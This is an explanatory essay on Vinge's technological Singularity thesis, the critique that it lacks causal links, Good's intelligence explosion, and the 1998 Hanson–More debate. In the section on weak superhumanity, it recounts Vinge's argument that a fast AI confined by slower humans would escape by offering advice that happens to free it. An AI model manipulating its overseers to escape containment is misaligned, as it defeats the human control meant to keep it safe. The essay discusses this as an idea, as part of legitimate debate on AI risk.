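# Vernor Vinge's Singularity thesis and the objection that it lacks a causal link

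## Vinge's Singularity and the demand for a mechanism

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "technological Singularity" for the change that follows when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. He made his fullest case for it in 1993, when he predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Critics have objected for almost three decades that his argument lacks a causal link, because he pointed to rising curves and striking comparisons without explaining how present technology would bring the change about.

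### How the idea grew

Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, gave up teaching in 2000 to write fiction full time. His first story appeared in 1965, and he became known for what Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) called gripping hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to keep to plausible science. He wrote about greater intelligence from early on. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

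Vinge said in a 2001 interview, excerpted in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The panel was probably part of that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, since Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, recalled a remark from the audience at that conference. He had come to think that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable.

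Vinge published this idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Part of the piece is a novelist's complaint that if intelligences greater than our own are coming soon, nobody can write a realistic story about an interstellar future, and an author who wants a setting more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war to keep the world intelligible. Vinge compared the transition with the centre of a black hole.

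The full argument came a decade later, when NASA asked him to give a talk. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium took place at the agency's Lewis Research Center on 30 and 31 March 1993, and its purpose was to stimulate thinking about the sciences that space exploration would require over the next thousand years. Vinge's own horizon was much shorter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) still held to those dates. He described four routes to it:

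- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he used "singularity" loosely, borrowing from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to predict. The word has caused confusion from the start because in mathematics it often marks a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge did not mean it in that sense, so the objection that nothing in the real world grows to infinity does not apply to his thesis.

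### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

While preparing the NASA paper, Vinge looked for precursors and found that the word "singularity" had been used before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing. In that memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later authors often quote these words as von Neumann's own. Ulam quotes von Neumann in the sentence just before them but doesn't put these words in quotation marks, so it isn't clear which of them chose the word "singularity".

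Vinge saw von Neumann's remark as a forerunner of his own idea, but he thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", meaning ordinary technology accumulating ever faster. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The missing mechanism came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good briefly gave a reason for the acceleration that Ulam's sentence only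 describes, and when Vinge's defenders look for a mechanism in the 1993 paper, they mostly find Good's reasoning.

### Kurzweil's Singularity is a different claim

Many people first learned of the Singularity from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued for it on different grounds. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, held that technology as a whole behaves like an evolutionary process. People use the better methods of one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money and effort, so the rate of growth itself increases. When one approach reaches its limits, as Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, engineers move to another and growth continues.

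Kurzweil's best-known evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded from this and similar trends that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He describes the Singularity as technological change so fast and so deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

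Two hypothetical cases show how the theses differ. If progress in computing stopped tomorrow, no new approach replaced it, and biologists then found a way to raise human intelligence far beyond its present range, Kurzweil's law would have failed in its central case. Vinge's Singularity would still be under way, since he counted biology among the routes to it and remarked in 1998 that it might have only an indirect connection with trends in computer chips. If instead every measure of progress kept rising for decades but no mind above the human level ever appeared, Vinge would have said that there had been no Singularity. Such a world might still qualify under Kurzweil's definition, which is based on the speed and depth of change.

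Vinge's and Kurzweil's theses do overlap. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who would make themselves more intelligent still. The objection to extrapolation (extending a past trend into the future without explaining what keeps it going) therefore applies to Vinge's step from faster hardware to a date for superhuman minds, but not to his claims about what would happen once such minds existed.

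Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who helped popularise the idea of an intelligence explosion, complained that people kept conflating these positions. He sorted them into three schools, associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and argued that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, for instance, assumes that smarter minds arriving along the way will not change its slope. His division is slightly too neat, since Vinge also adopted Good's intelligence explosion, but he is right to warn against conflating the positions.

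Critics have not always distinguished Vinge's argument from Kurzweil's. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the singularity, which he defined as exponential technological growth worked through to its logical conclusion. He treated superintelligent beings as one of the marvels that such growth is supposed to deliver, alongside tiny robots in the bloodstream. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but in Vinge's argument superhuman intelligence is the cause of the upheaval rather than one of its effects. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, credited Vinge with popularising the idea but directed his criticism at Kurzweil. He took the key to Kurzweil's argument to be Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Such objections may not all apply to Vinge.

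### Trends, analogies and mechanisms

A causal link is a stated mechanism by which one step of an argument would bring about the next. People often base predictions on a trend or an analogy instead, which may turn out to be a good guide but doesn't explain why the predicted thing should happen.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, organised by the economist Hanson (1998), includes a neat example of a trend. One of the thirteen commentators, Alexander Chislenko, recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A child who is one metre tall at five would reach two metres at ten, four metres at fifteen, and a giraffe's height of about five metres before he turned seventeen. The early measurements may be accurate, but they don't show when the doubling will stop. Someone who knows how bones grow can predict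 that, because they know what produces the trend.

An analogy applies a result from one case to another that resembles it. A baker whose shop has prospered in one town opens a second in the next town and expects the same success. She may well be right, but she has not said what made the first shop prosper. If it was the railway station across the street, the resemblance between the towns gives her little reason to expect the second shop to do as well.

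A savings account that pays five percent a year is a simple example of growth with a known mechanism. The bank adds the interest to the balance and calculates the next year's interest on the larger sum, so the money doubles in a little over fourteen years. The saver can explain why the balance grows faster each year and list in advance what would stop it, such as a withdrawal, a rate cut or the failure of the bank. The intelligence explosion is supposed to work the same way, with intelligence in place of money. The dispute is largely over how quickly intelligence would compound and whether that rate would hold.

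Vinge supported his thesis with a trend (the hardware curve), an analogy and a mechanism. Of the weeks after the event, he wrote "I have only analogies to point to", and the analogy he had in mind was the rise of humankind among the animals. In a 2008 passage that Gizmodo quoted, he still based the possibility of a sudden transition partly on that comparison and partly on how fast malicious software can spread. He described the mechanism only briefly in the 1993 paper, arguing that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be faster, and that there seems no reason why it should not include creating still more intelligent entities.

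Vinge wrote in 1998 that there was "a large variety of mechanisms" by which a Singularity might come, and he listed the routes from his 1993 paper and a few later additions. These are possible sources of a superhuman mind, but the critics want to know what would cause any of them to produce one.

### The four links

The argument has several steps, and an objection to one of them may have no force against the next. When the route runs through computers, there are four:

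- Link 1 is the step from faster hardware to machines of human-level intelligence. Computing power does not turn into thought by itself, so somebody has to explain where the software comes from.
- Link 2 is the step from human-level machines to superhuman ones. Here the thing to explain is why progress should continue past the human level instead of stalling near it.
- Link 3 is the step from the first superhuman machines to ever smarter ones at ever shorter intervals. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and it needs a reason why each improvement should make the next one come sooner.
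- Link 4 is the step from superhuman intelligence to a rapid transformation of the world. Factories, experiments, laws and habits all take time, and somebody has to say how a clever machine would get past them.

Vinge touched on the first of these when he answered Chislenko. He agreed that people tend to fix on whichever trend is most exciting, but defended his own attention to hardware by citing a "plausible connection between powerful computation and the creation of superhuman intelligence". That connection is Link 1, and calling it plausible does not explain how it works.

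The full conclusion requires every link on the route to hold. If each of the four has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 41 percent chance. But Vinge's thesis could survive the failure of one link. Biological enhancement of humans would bypass Link 1, and Vinge's definition is already met once greater-than-human intelligence brings a profound change, whether or not a runaway follows.

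Vinge called the transition a soft takeoff if it lasts years, perhaps with people still disputing when it began and ended, and a hard takeoff if it happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious precursors. In the wider debate, a hard takeoff can last from hours to months, and a soft one from years to a century. Vinge placed Kurzweil among the authors who expect a soft takeoff. Vinge himself thought a hard one likely and hoped to be wrong, since it would leave nobody time to plan. Both count as the Singularity in his sense, so a critic who shows that the change would take forty years has refuted only the hard takeoff.

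### Two strengths of the complaint

The objection that there is no causal link can mean either that the thesis doesn't describe a mechanism or that no mechanism could exist. Suppose a friend says her savings will double within a year. If a listener objects that she hasn't said how, she can answer by describing her plan. Another listener might say it can't happen because no bank pays 100 percent interest. He is making a claim about what banks pay, and he needs to give evidence for it.

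The weaker form of the objection is that Vinge gave no mechanism, or one that was not detailed enough. This is a criticism of the argument as he wrote it, and his conclusion may still be true. Anyone who later supplies a detailed account of the missing step has met the objection, even if they have not yet shown that the account is correct.

The stronger form of the objection is that no mechanism could work. A critic who says this has to name the obstacle. It might be diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or intelligence yields less improvement than the one before, or a bottleneck, where a shortage of one input, such as experiments or computing power, limits progress however plentiful everything else is. Both are empirical claims, so evidence can count for or against them. Critics sometimes move from the weaker complaint to the stronger one without offering such evidence,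 but the lack of an explanation so far for how something would happen is only slight evidence that it can't.

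## Vinge's 1993 argument in its strongest form

Vinge wrote an essay rather than a proof, and he scattered his reasons among warnings, jokes and remarks on science fiction. For the route that runs through computers, they amount to four premises, one for each link:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving until it at least matches the human brain, and people will then manage to build machines of human-level intelligence.
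2. Soon afterwards there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
3. Those machines will design still more intelligent ones, at ever shorter intervals.
4. Minds of that kind will transform the world about as deeply as humans have, and much faster.

If all four premises are true, technology will create greater-than-human intelligence and a rapid upheaval will follow, which is what Vinge means by the Singularity. None of the premises contains a date, so all four could be true even if Vinge's predicted timing is wrong.

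The list leaves out Vinge's best-known claim, that nobody can know what lies beyond the Singularity. Yudkowsky treats this as logically distinct from the intelligence explosion. In its strong form, the claim is that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's next move would require playing at its level. Even if true, this gives no reason to think that such a mind will ever exist. It is also in tension with premise 4, which is itself a prediction about what superhuman minds will do to the world. Premise 4 therefore has to be a coarse prediction, like that of a weak player who can't foresee any of Deep Blue's moves but can still be confident of losing to it.

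### Hardware and the dates

Vinge supports premise 1 with the trend in computer hardware, where progress had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on this trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. A forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving, so Vinge gave exact years, 2005 to 2030.

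Vinge watched hardware because he thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from computers until they had the raw power of a brain. He allowed that a weaker machine might manage it if its makers would settle for a mind that was literally slow, but he called this far-fetched. He expected the software to take many false starts and much experimentation, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This gives a defender at least part of a mechanism connecting hardware with intelligence, because abundant computing power lets researchers keep experimenting after many failures, though it doesn't show that any of the attempts would succeed.

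Nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about fifteen years and a gap of ten in about fifty.

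In that case, Vinge did not think the curve would last fifty years. Chips become harder to design as they grow more complex, and he thought engineers could keep up only by automating more of the design work. If machines never became clever enough to take over that work, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful computers but no way to improve them further, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

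Vinge expected the same outcome if either Roger Penrose or John Searle, two well-known critics of machine intelligence, turned out to be right. Penrose, a physicist, had argued that human thought may depend on physical effects that no ordinary computer reproduces, and Searle, a philosopher, had argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with notes from 2003, in which he named a failure to master software as the strongest argument against his thesis.

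These conditions all concern whether superhuman machines will arrive. In the essay, Vinge never describes a world where such machines exist but no runaway follows, which suggests he had little doubt about the later links. His window for their arrival has about four years left. Quiggin subtitled his October 2026 essay "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle is partly a joke about forecasts that keep getting postponed, but taken literally, it would put the machines' arrival about sixteen years past Vinge's limit.

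### Past the human level

Vinge gave almost no support for premise 2 where he stated it. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, "there is little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Readers have to gather the reasons for this confidence from elsewhere in the essay and from Good.

One reason is speed. Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as a human does but faster, and he introduced the idea while arguing that nobody could keep such a machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, they would surely think of helpful-sounding advice that also happened to set them free. At that ratio, three years of the prisoner's thinking would take about a minute and a half of the jailers' time. Vinge guessed that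 a weakly superhuman machine would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", but at the same ratio two weeks would give it more than 38,000 years of thought.

Faster hardware is a real mechanism for weak superhumanity. If a program thinks at the human level on one computer, it will usually think faster on a faster computer, without any new discovery about intelligence. Premise 2 then needs only premise 1 and some further progress in hardware.

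Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, where the mind is better in kind rather than just faster. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. A dog's mind sped up a million times would get through those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" first.

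The bracketed remark is more important than its placement suggests. A fast dog can't work on its own rewiring, but a fast human-level machine could study how it works and look for improvements, and it could have thousands of years of its own time to do so while its makers were on holiday. In the strongest version of the argument, then, human engineers don't have to build strongly superhuman machines directly. Weakly superhuman machines might do it, and the harder half of premise 2 would then become part of premise 3.

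Good had a different reason, based on cost. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) responds to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needed a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people could already make human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could get an ultraintelligent machine for double the price.

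Three years earlier, Good (1962) had explained the source of this optimism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to the equivalent of a baby Newton and beyond.

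This is an analogy between the time evolution took and the money engineers would have to spend. It has some force because it suggests that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small compared with everything that came before, and that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level. The inference is still loose, because a step that took evolution little time might be hard for engineers who don't know what changed.

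Good acknowledged that he might be wrong, because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into problems of organisation it cannot overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. This might also be why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, for example that the head may already be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy, which would not be a problem for a machine. He considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no such ceiling.

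He also expected the machines to pool their efforts. A human committee has to communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could exchange information so quickly that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Neither author showed that a closely connected group of human-level minds would become qualitatively better, but both identified a possible advantage of machines over people besides raw speed.

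### Good's argument for a runaway

Premise 3 has the clearest mechanism in the essay, which Vinge took from Good, whom he quotes at length. Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people had built, and its successor would be a better designer still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

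Good also answered a minor objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself instead, adding new equipment until it was unrecognizable.

The argument is nearly a deduction as far as the first successor. If people can build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine should be able to improve on their best work, unless their best work was already the best possible. Calling the result an "explosion" is a much stronger claim. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor 110, the next 115, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but none will ever pass 120. A runaway requires that the improvements not shrink this quickly and that the intervals between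 them not grow.

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction and said that its strong version requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all, counting itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round contains more than a hundred improvements and the number is still rising. Good gave no reason to expect an average above one. In a later, much longer study that begins from Good's paragraph, Yudkowsky still classed the subject as an open problem.

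Vinge added the claim that the intervals would shorten. His only support was that there "seems no reason" why this should not happen, so a critic could answer him by giving a reason. But one version of the loop, based on weak superhumanity, would speed up. Suppose that machines need a year to design computers that run them twice as fast. At double speed, they would finish the next doubling in six months and the one after that in three, and the whole series would fit within two years, until it reached some physical limit. The calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that only thinking takes time. Both assumptions may be false, but they are specific enough to check against evidence.

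Later authors have tried to fill in what Good left out. The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* splits Good's single loop into three, one each for AI's improvements to its own software, to chip technology, and to chip production.

### Evolution and simulation

Vinge supported premise 4 with what he called the best analogy he could see, which compares three ways of finding out what works.

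Natural selection is the slowest problem-solving process in Vinge's argument. He granted that animals solve problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection allows. If a valley turns cold, for example, animals with thicker fur survive more often and leave more young, and after many generations the whole population has thick fur. Vinge wrote that in this process "the world acts as its own simulator". Nothing predicts the effect of a variation in advance, so each one is tested by whether the animals that carry it live or die, which takes a lifetime.

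Humans can run the test in their heads. Someone who moves into the same valley imagines wrapping herself in a hide, sees that it would fall off, imagines tying it at the waist, and goes to look for a cord. She rejects the first design in seconds, without risking death from cold, and can try another at once. Vinge wrote that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.

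Vinge argued that by building machines that can run these simulations much faster still, people are entering a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He expected that developments people had thought might take a million years, if they happened at all, would happen within a century.

This comparison is the closest the essay comes to a mechanism for premise 4. Each step reduces the time and resources needed for a trial, which should speed up invention. The comparison also gives some support to premise 3, since minds can work on machine design by simulation, and Vinge placed the comparison directly after his sentence about ever more intelligent entities.

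The rest of the comparison remains an analogy. Humans sped up invention through a new method, imagining the results of a change instead of leaving natural selection to test it. Vinge described the next step as the same method at a higher speed, and his own example of the dog shows that speed alone may not achieve much. A defender could answer that humans transformed the earth with a speed advantage of only some thousands over natural selection, so a further factor of a million might be enough whether or not the minds are better in kind. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that invention is limited by speed of thought. The woman in the valley could rely on her imagination because she knew from experience how hides behave. Where nobody knows the relevant facts, somebody has to run tests in the world, and even the best design has to be made before anyone can use it.

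### Four routes

Vinge was also more confident because he saw several possible routes to superhuman intelligence. If four independent routes each had a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76 percent.

But his routes are not independent. Vinge said that the first three (AI, networks and human-computer interfaces) depend largely on better hardware, and he added in his 2003 notes that biological enhancement does too, indirectly. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that hardware improves enough, and that each route would then have a 75 percent chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 40 percent, instead of the 76 percent it would be if the routes were independent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the related mistake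 of slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes and so becoming nearly certain that one will succeed.

The routes do help in another way, because they don't all face the same obstacle. Those that start from people bypass Link 1, since nobody has to work out how to build a mind from nothing. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than AI alone, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

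Vinge's suggestions for research included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and designing local networks that would make a group of people more effective than its members. In the magazine version, he estimated that a direct connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, though it would need a vast number of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new high-capacity channel to an adult brain would be even harder, so he suggested giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He admitted that some of his ideas were a little scary.

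Good also considered a biological alternative. He wrote that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for an explosive development in science and the arts would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way to break through that ceiling.

### Competition

Vinge argued that people would build superhuman machines if they could, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it.

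This argument includes a mechanism, and its strength is that nobody has to aim for superhuman intelligence. A company automates its accounts because that saves money next year, an army automates its radar because a rival might do so first, and each purchase pays for the next round of research. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might do harm on that scale instead.

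Vinge used the same reasoning against proposals to build safety rules into the machines. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Competition explains why people would keep trying, but it doesn't make success more likely if one of the links is impossible, as Vinge concedes with his "if". Vinge also assumes that no ban would cover everybody able to do the work. If only a few organisations could build such machines, and each could check what the others were doing, they might all hold back, and Vinge gave no reason why that could never happen.

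### Nielsen's probabilities

The physicist Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, restated Vinge's argument as three claims:

- A: within a hundred years or so, people will build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers will rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and so become far more intelligent than people.
- C: this will transform the world so much that it becomes utterly unrecognisable.

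Claim A corresponds to Link 1 and claim C to Link 4, while claim B combines Links 2 and 3. Since Nielsen assumed that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, the probability of the Singularity is a product:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Someone who gives each of the three factors a probability of 0.1 gets 0.001, or 0.1 percent, while giving each 0.9 yields 0.729, or about 73 percent. Nielsen's own lower limit was 0.2 percent, because he thought a reasonable person would not put p(C|B) below 0.2. He suggested a range of roughly 1 to 50 percent for people with more moderate views.

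Nielsen argued that extreme values imply knowledge that nobody has, though he did not argue for any particular value. A sceptic who puts the chance of human-level AI within a century at 1 percent is claiming a deep insight into how human thought works and why computers can't match it, and an enthusiast who says 99 percent is claiming to know that no serious obstacle lies ahead. Nielsen mentioned a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time.

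One of Nielsen's readers objected that the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. This is a fair criticism of the ranges, though not of the formula. With four links instead of three claims, 0.9 for each gives 66 percent instead of 73, and 0.1 for each gives 0.01 percent instead of 0.1. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the smaller steps must multiply to the probability of the original one. He is correct, but the smaller steps then deserve higher probabilities, which a person wary of overconfidence may be reluctant to assign. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who refuses to give high probabilities to individual steps can make almost anything look impossible.

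The formula also covers only one way of reaching C. Another reader pointed out that machines with only human-level intelligence might transform the world without improving themselves, since people could copy them as easily as any other software and run them at high speed. Vinge's routes through biology and interfaces don't depend on claim A. The product therefore estimates the chance of a Singularity by the computer route alone, and the chance by any route must be at least as high.

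The sceptic who gives each claim 0.1 and the enthusiast who gives each 0.9 differ by a factor of nine on each claim but 729 on the conclusion, so their totals exaggerate how far apart they are on any one step. Totals can also hide a disagreement. If one person gives claim A a probability of 0.1 and the other two claims 0.9 each, and another gives only claim C 0.1, both totals are about 8 percent. But the first person doubts that people will build thinking machines, and the second doubts that such machines would change very much. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, is closer to the second. He finds it slightly more plausible at present that AI will radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected than that it will grow to take over the whole economy. A machine that could do any intellectual work as well as a person would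 refute the first doubter, but the second could reasonably reply that physical projects such as railways would still take time to build.

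## The 1998 debate: Hanson and More against Vinge

In 1998 Robin Hanson organized a debate about Vernor Vinge's version of the Singularity. He complained that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that nobody examined any single claim closely, and he chose Vinge's version because Vinge was the person most associated with the word. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) reported asking 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings. Thirteen, including Hanson, supplied them, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 19 September, anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

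Hanson invited comments from I. J. Good, who had supplied the argument for Link 3, and from Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them wrote one.

Most of those who did write were sympathetic to the idea of superhuman minds. Hanson thought that within a century people would probably begin copying human minds into computers and speeding them up. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence. Hanson mainly disputed the runaway (Link 3), while More doubted the step past the human level (Link 2) and the rapid change in the world afterwards (Link 4).

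### If each improvement is harder than the last

Hanson began with how he thought some readers pictured the runaway. An engineer redesigns herself to be 1 percent smarter. She can then do all her mental work 1 percent faster, including the next redesign, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. Hanson pointed out that this assumes becoming 1 percent smarter stays equally hard however smart she gets.

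An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the first step takes 10 days. If the difficulty never changes, the second step takes 9.9 days, the third 9.8 and the hundredth 3.7. These times form a geometric series that adds up to 10 × 1.01 / 0.01 = 1,010 days, so infinitely many steps would fit into less than three years. Vinge did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and some physical limit would stop the process first. But the engineer would reach that limit abruptly. On day 1,000 she would be about 100 times as smart as at the start, and nine days later about 1,000 times.

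Now suppose each step is 1 percent harder than the last. Her ability and the difficulty rise together, so every step still takes 10 days, and her intelligence grows exponentially, like money in a savings account. If each step is 2 percent harder than the last, the second takes 10.1 days and the hundredth about 26. She keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

| Each step is | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
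|---|---|---|---|
| equally hard | 505 days | 253 days | 126 days |
| 1 percent harder than the last | 697 days | 697 days | 697 days |
| 2 percent harder than the last | about 1,000 days | about 2,000 days | about 3,900 days |

The slowest case takes only about twice as long as the fastest for the first doubling, but about thirty times as long for the third. Someone who saw only the early doublings could easily mistake one case for another.

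Rising difficulty is a reason to doubt Vinge's ever shorter intervals, because they would stop shrinking even if difficulty rose only as fast as ability.

Hanson's argument concerns the shape of the growth, but Vinge's hard takeoff also depends on its speed. If the first step took ten minutes instead of ten days, the engineer's intelligence in the exponential case would double in under twelve hours and keep doubling at that rate. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't rule out a hard takeoff by itself, but a defender who can't count on acceleration has to show that the steps would be very short from the beginning.

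Why should the difficulty rise? Hanson's answer was that people make the easiest improvements first, and he gave several examples:

- Students learn how to learn as well as learning facts, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off.
- Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains typically slow down, following a power law. If every doubling of output cuts the time per item by 20 percent, a worker gets the first cut by her second item, but she has to go from 64 items to 128 for the seventh.
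- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as the world found better ways to think and to teach. The rise was steady and did not accelerate.
- Computers and better communications made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law did not speed up, because their design tasks became harder too.

The last example is the most relevant because it contains a loop like the one Good described, in which engineers use computers to design better computers. Its result looks like the middle row of the table. Growth was still extremely fast, so the example counts against an accelerating runaway more than against rapid change. The other examples are looser comparisons. A student learns material that other people have already mastered, and a factory worker gets better at a job that someone else designed, but neither rebuilds their own mind. Rising IQ scores are weak evidence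 about a runaway unless the people who scored higher used their extra ability to raise the next generation's scores, which nobody in the debate showed.

Hanson also considered whether Vinge might mean that economic growth would accelerate. He argued that faster or smarter thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself increase the growth rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 percent annually. If quicker thinking adds 20 percent to its output, it will produce about 161 units in ten years instead of 134, but it will still be growing by 3 percent.

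A defender could reply that research differs from other work. If researchers permanently think twice as fast, they may make discoveries twice as often, which would raise the growth rate. But this argument holds only if discoveries don't become harder to make, an assumption Hanson had already questioned. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, and that greater intelligence would enlarge the economy. Since that process would have been under way for millennia, he saw no reason to expect anything faster than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

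### More's two doubts

More found two assumptions in Vinge's argument, and Vinge quoted them in his reply. The first is that superintelligence will follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically". The second is that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within a few weeks at most.

More accepted the premise of human-level AI but doubted that the rest of Vinge's idea would follow. He noticed that this was unusual, since most people who heard the idea had doubts only about human-level AI itself. He granted that weak superhumanity, meaning a human-level mind that runs very fast, would probably be easy. But he argued that such a mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of experiments.

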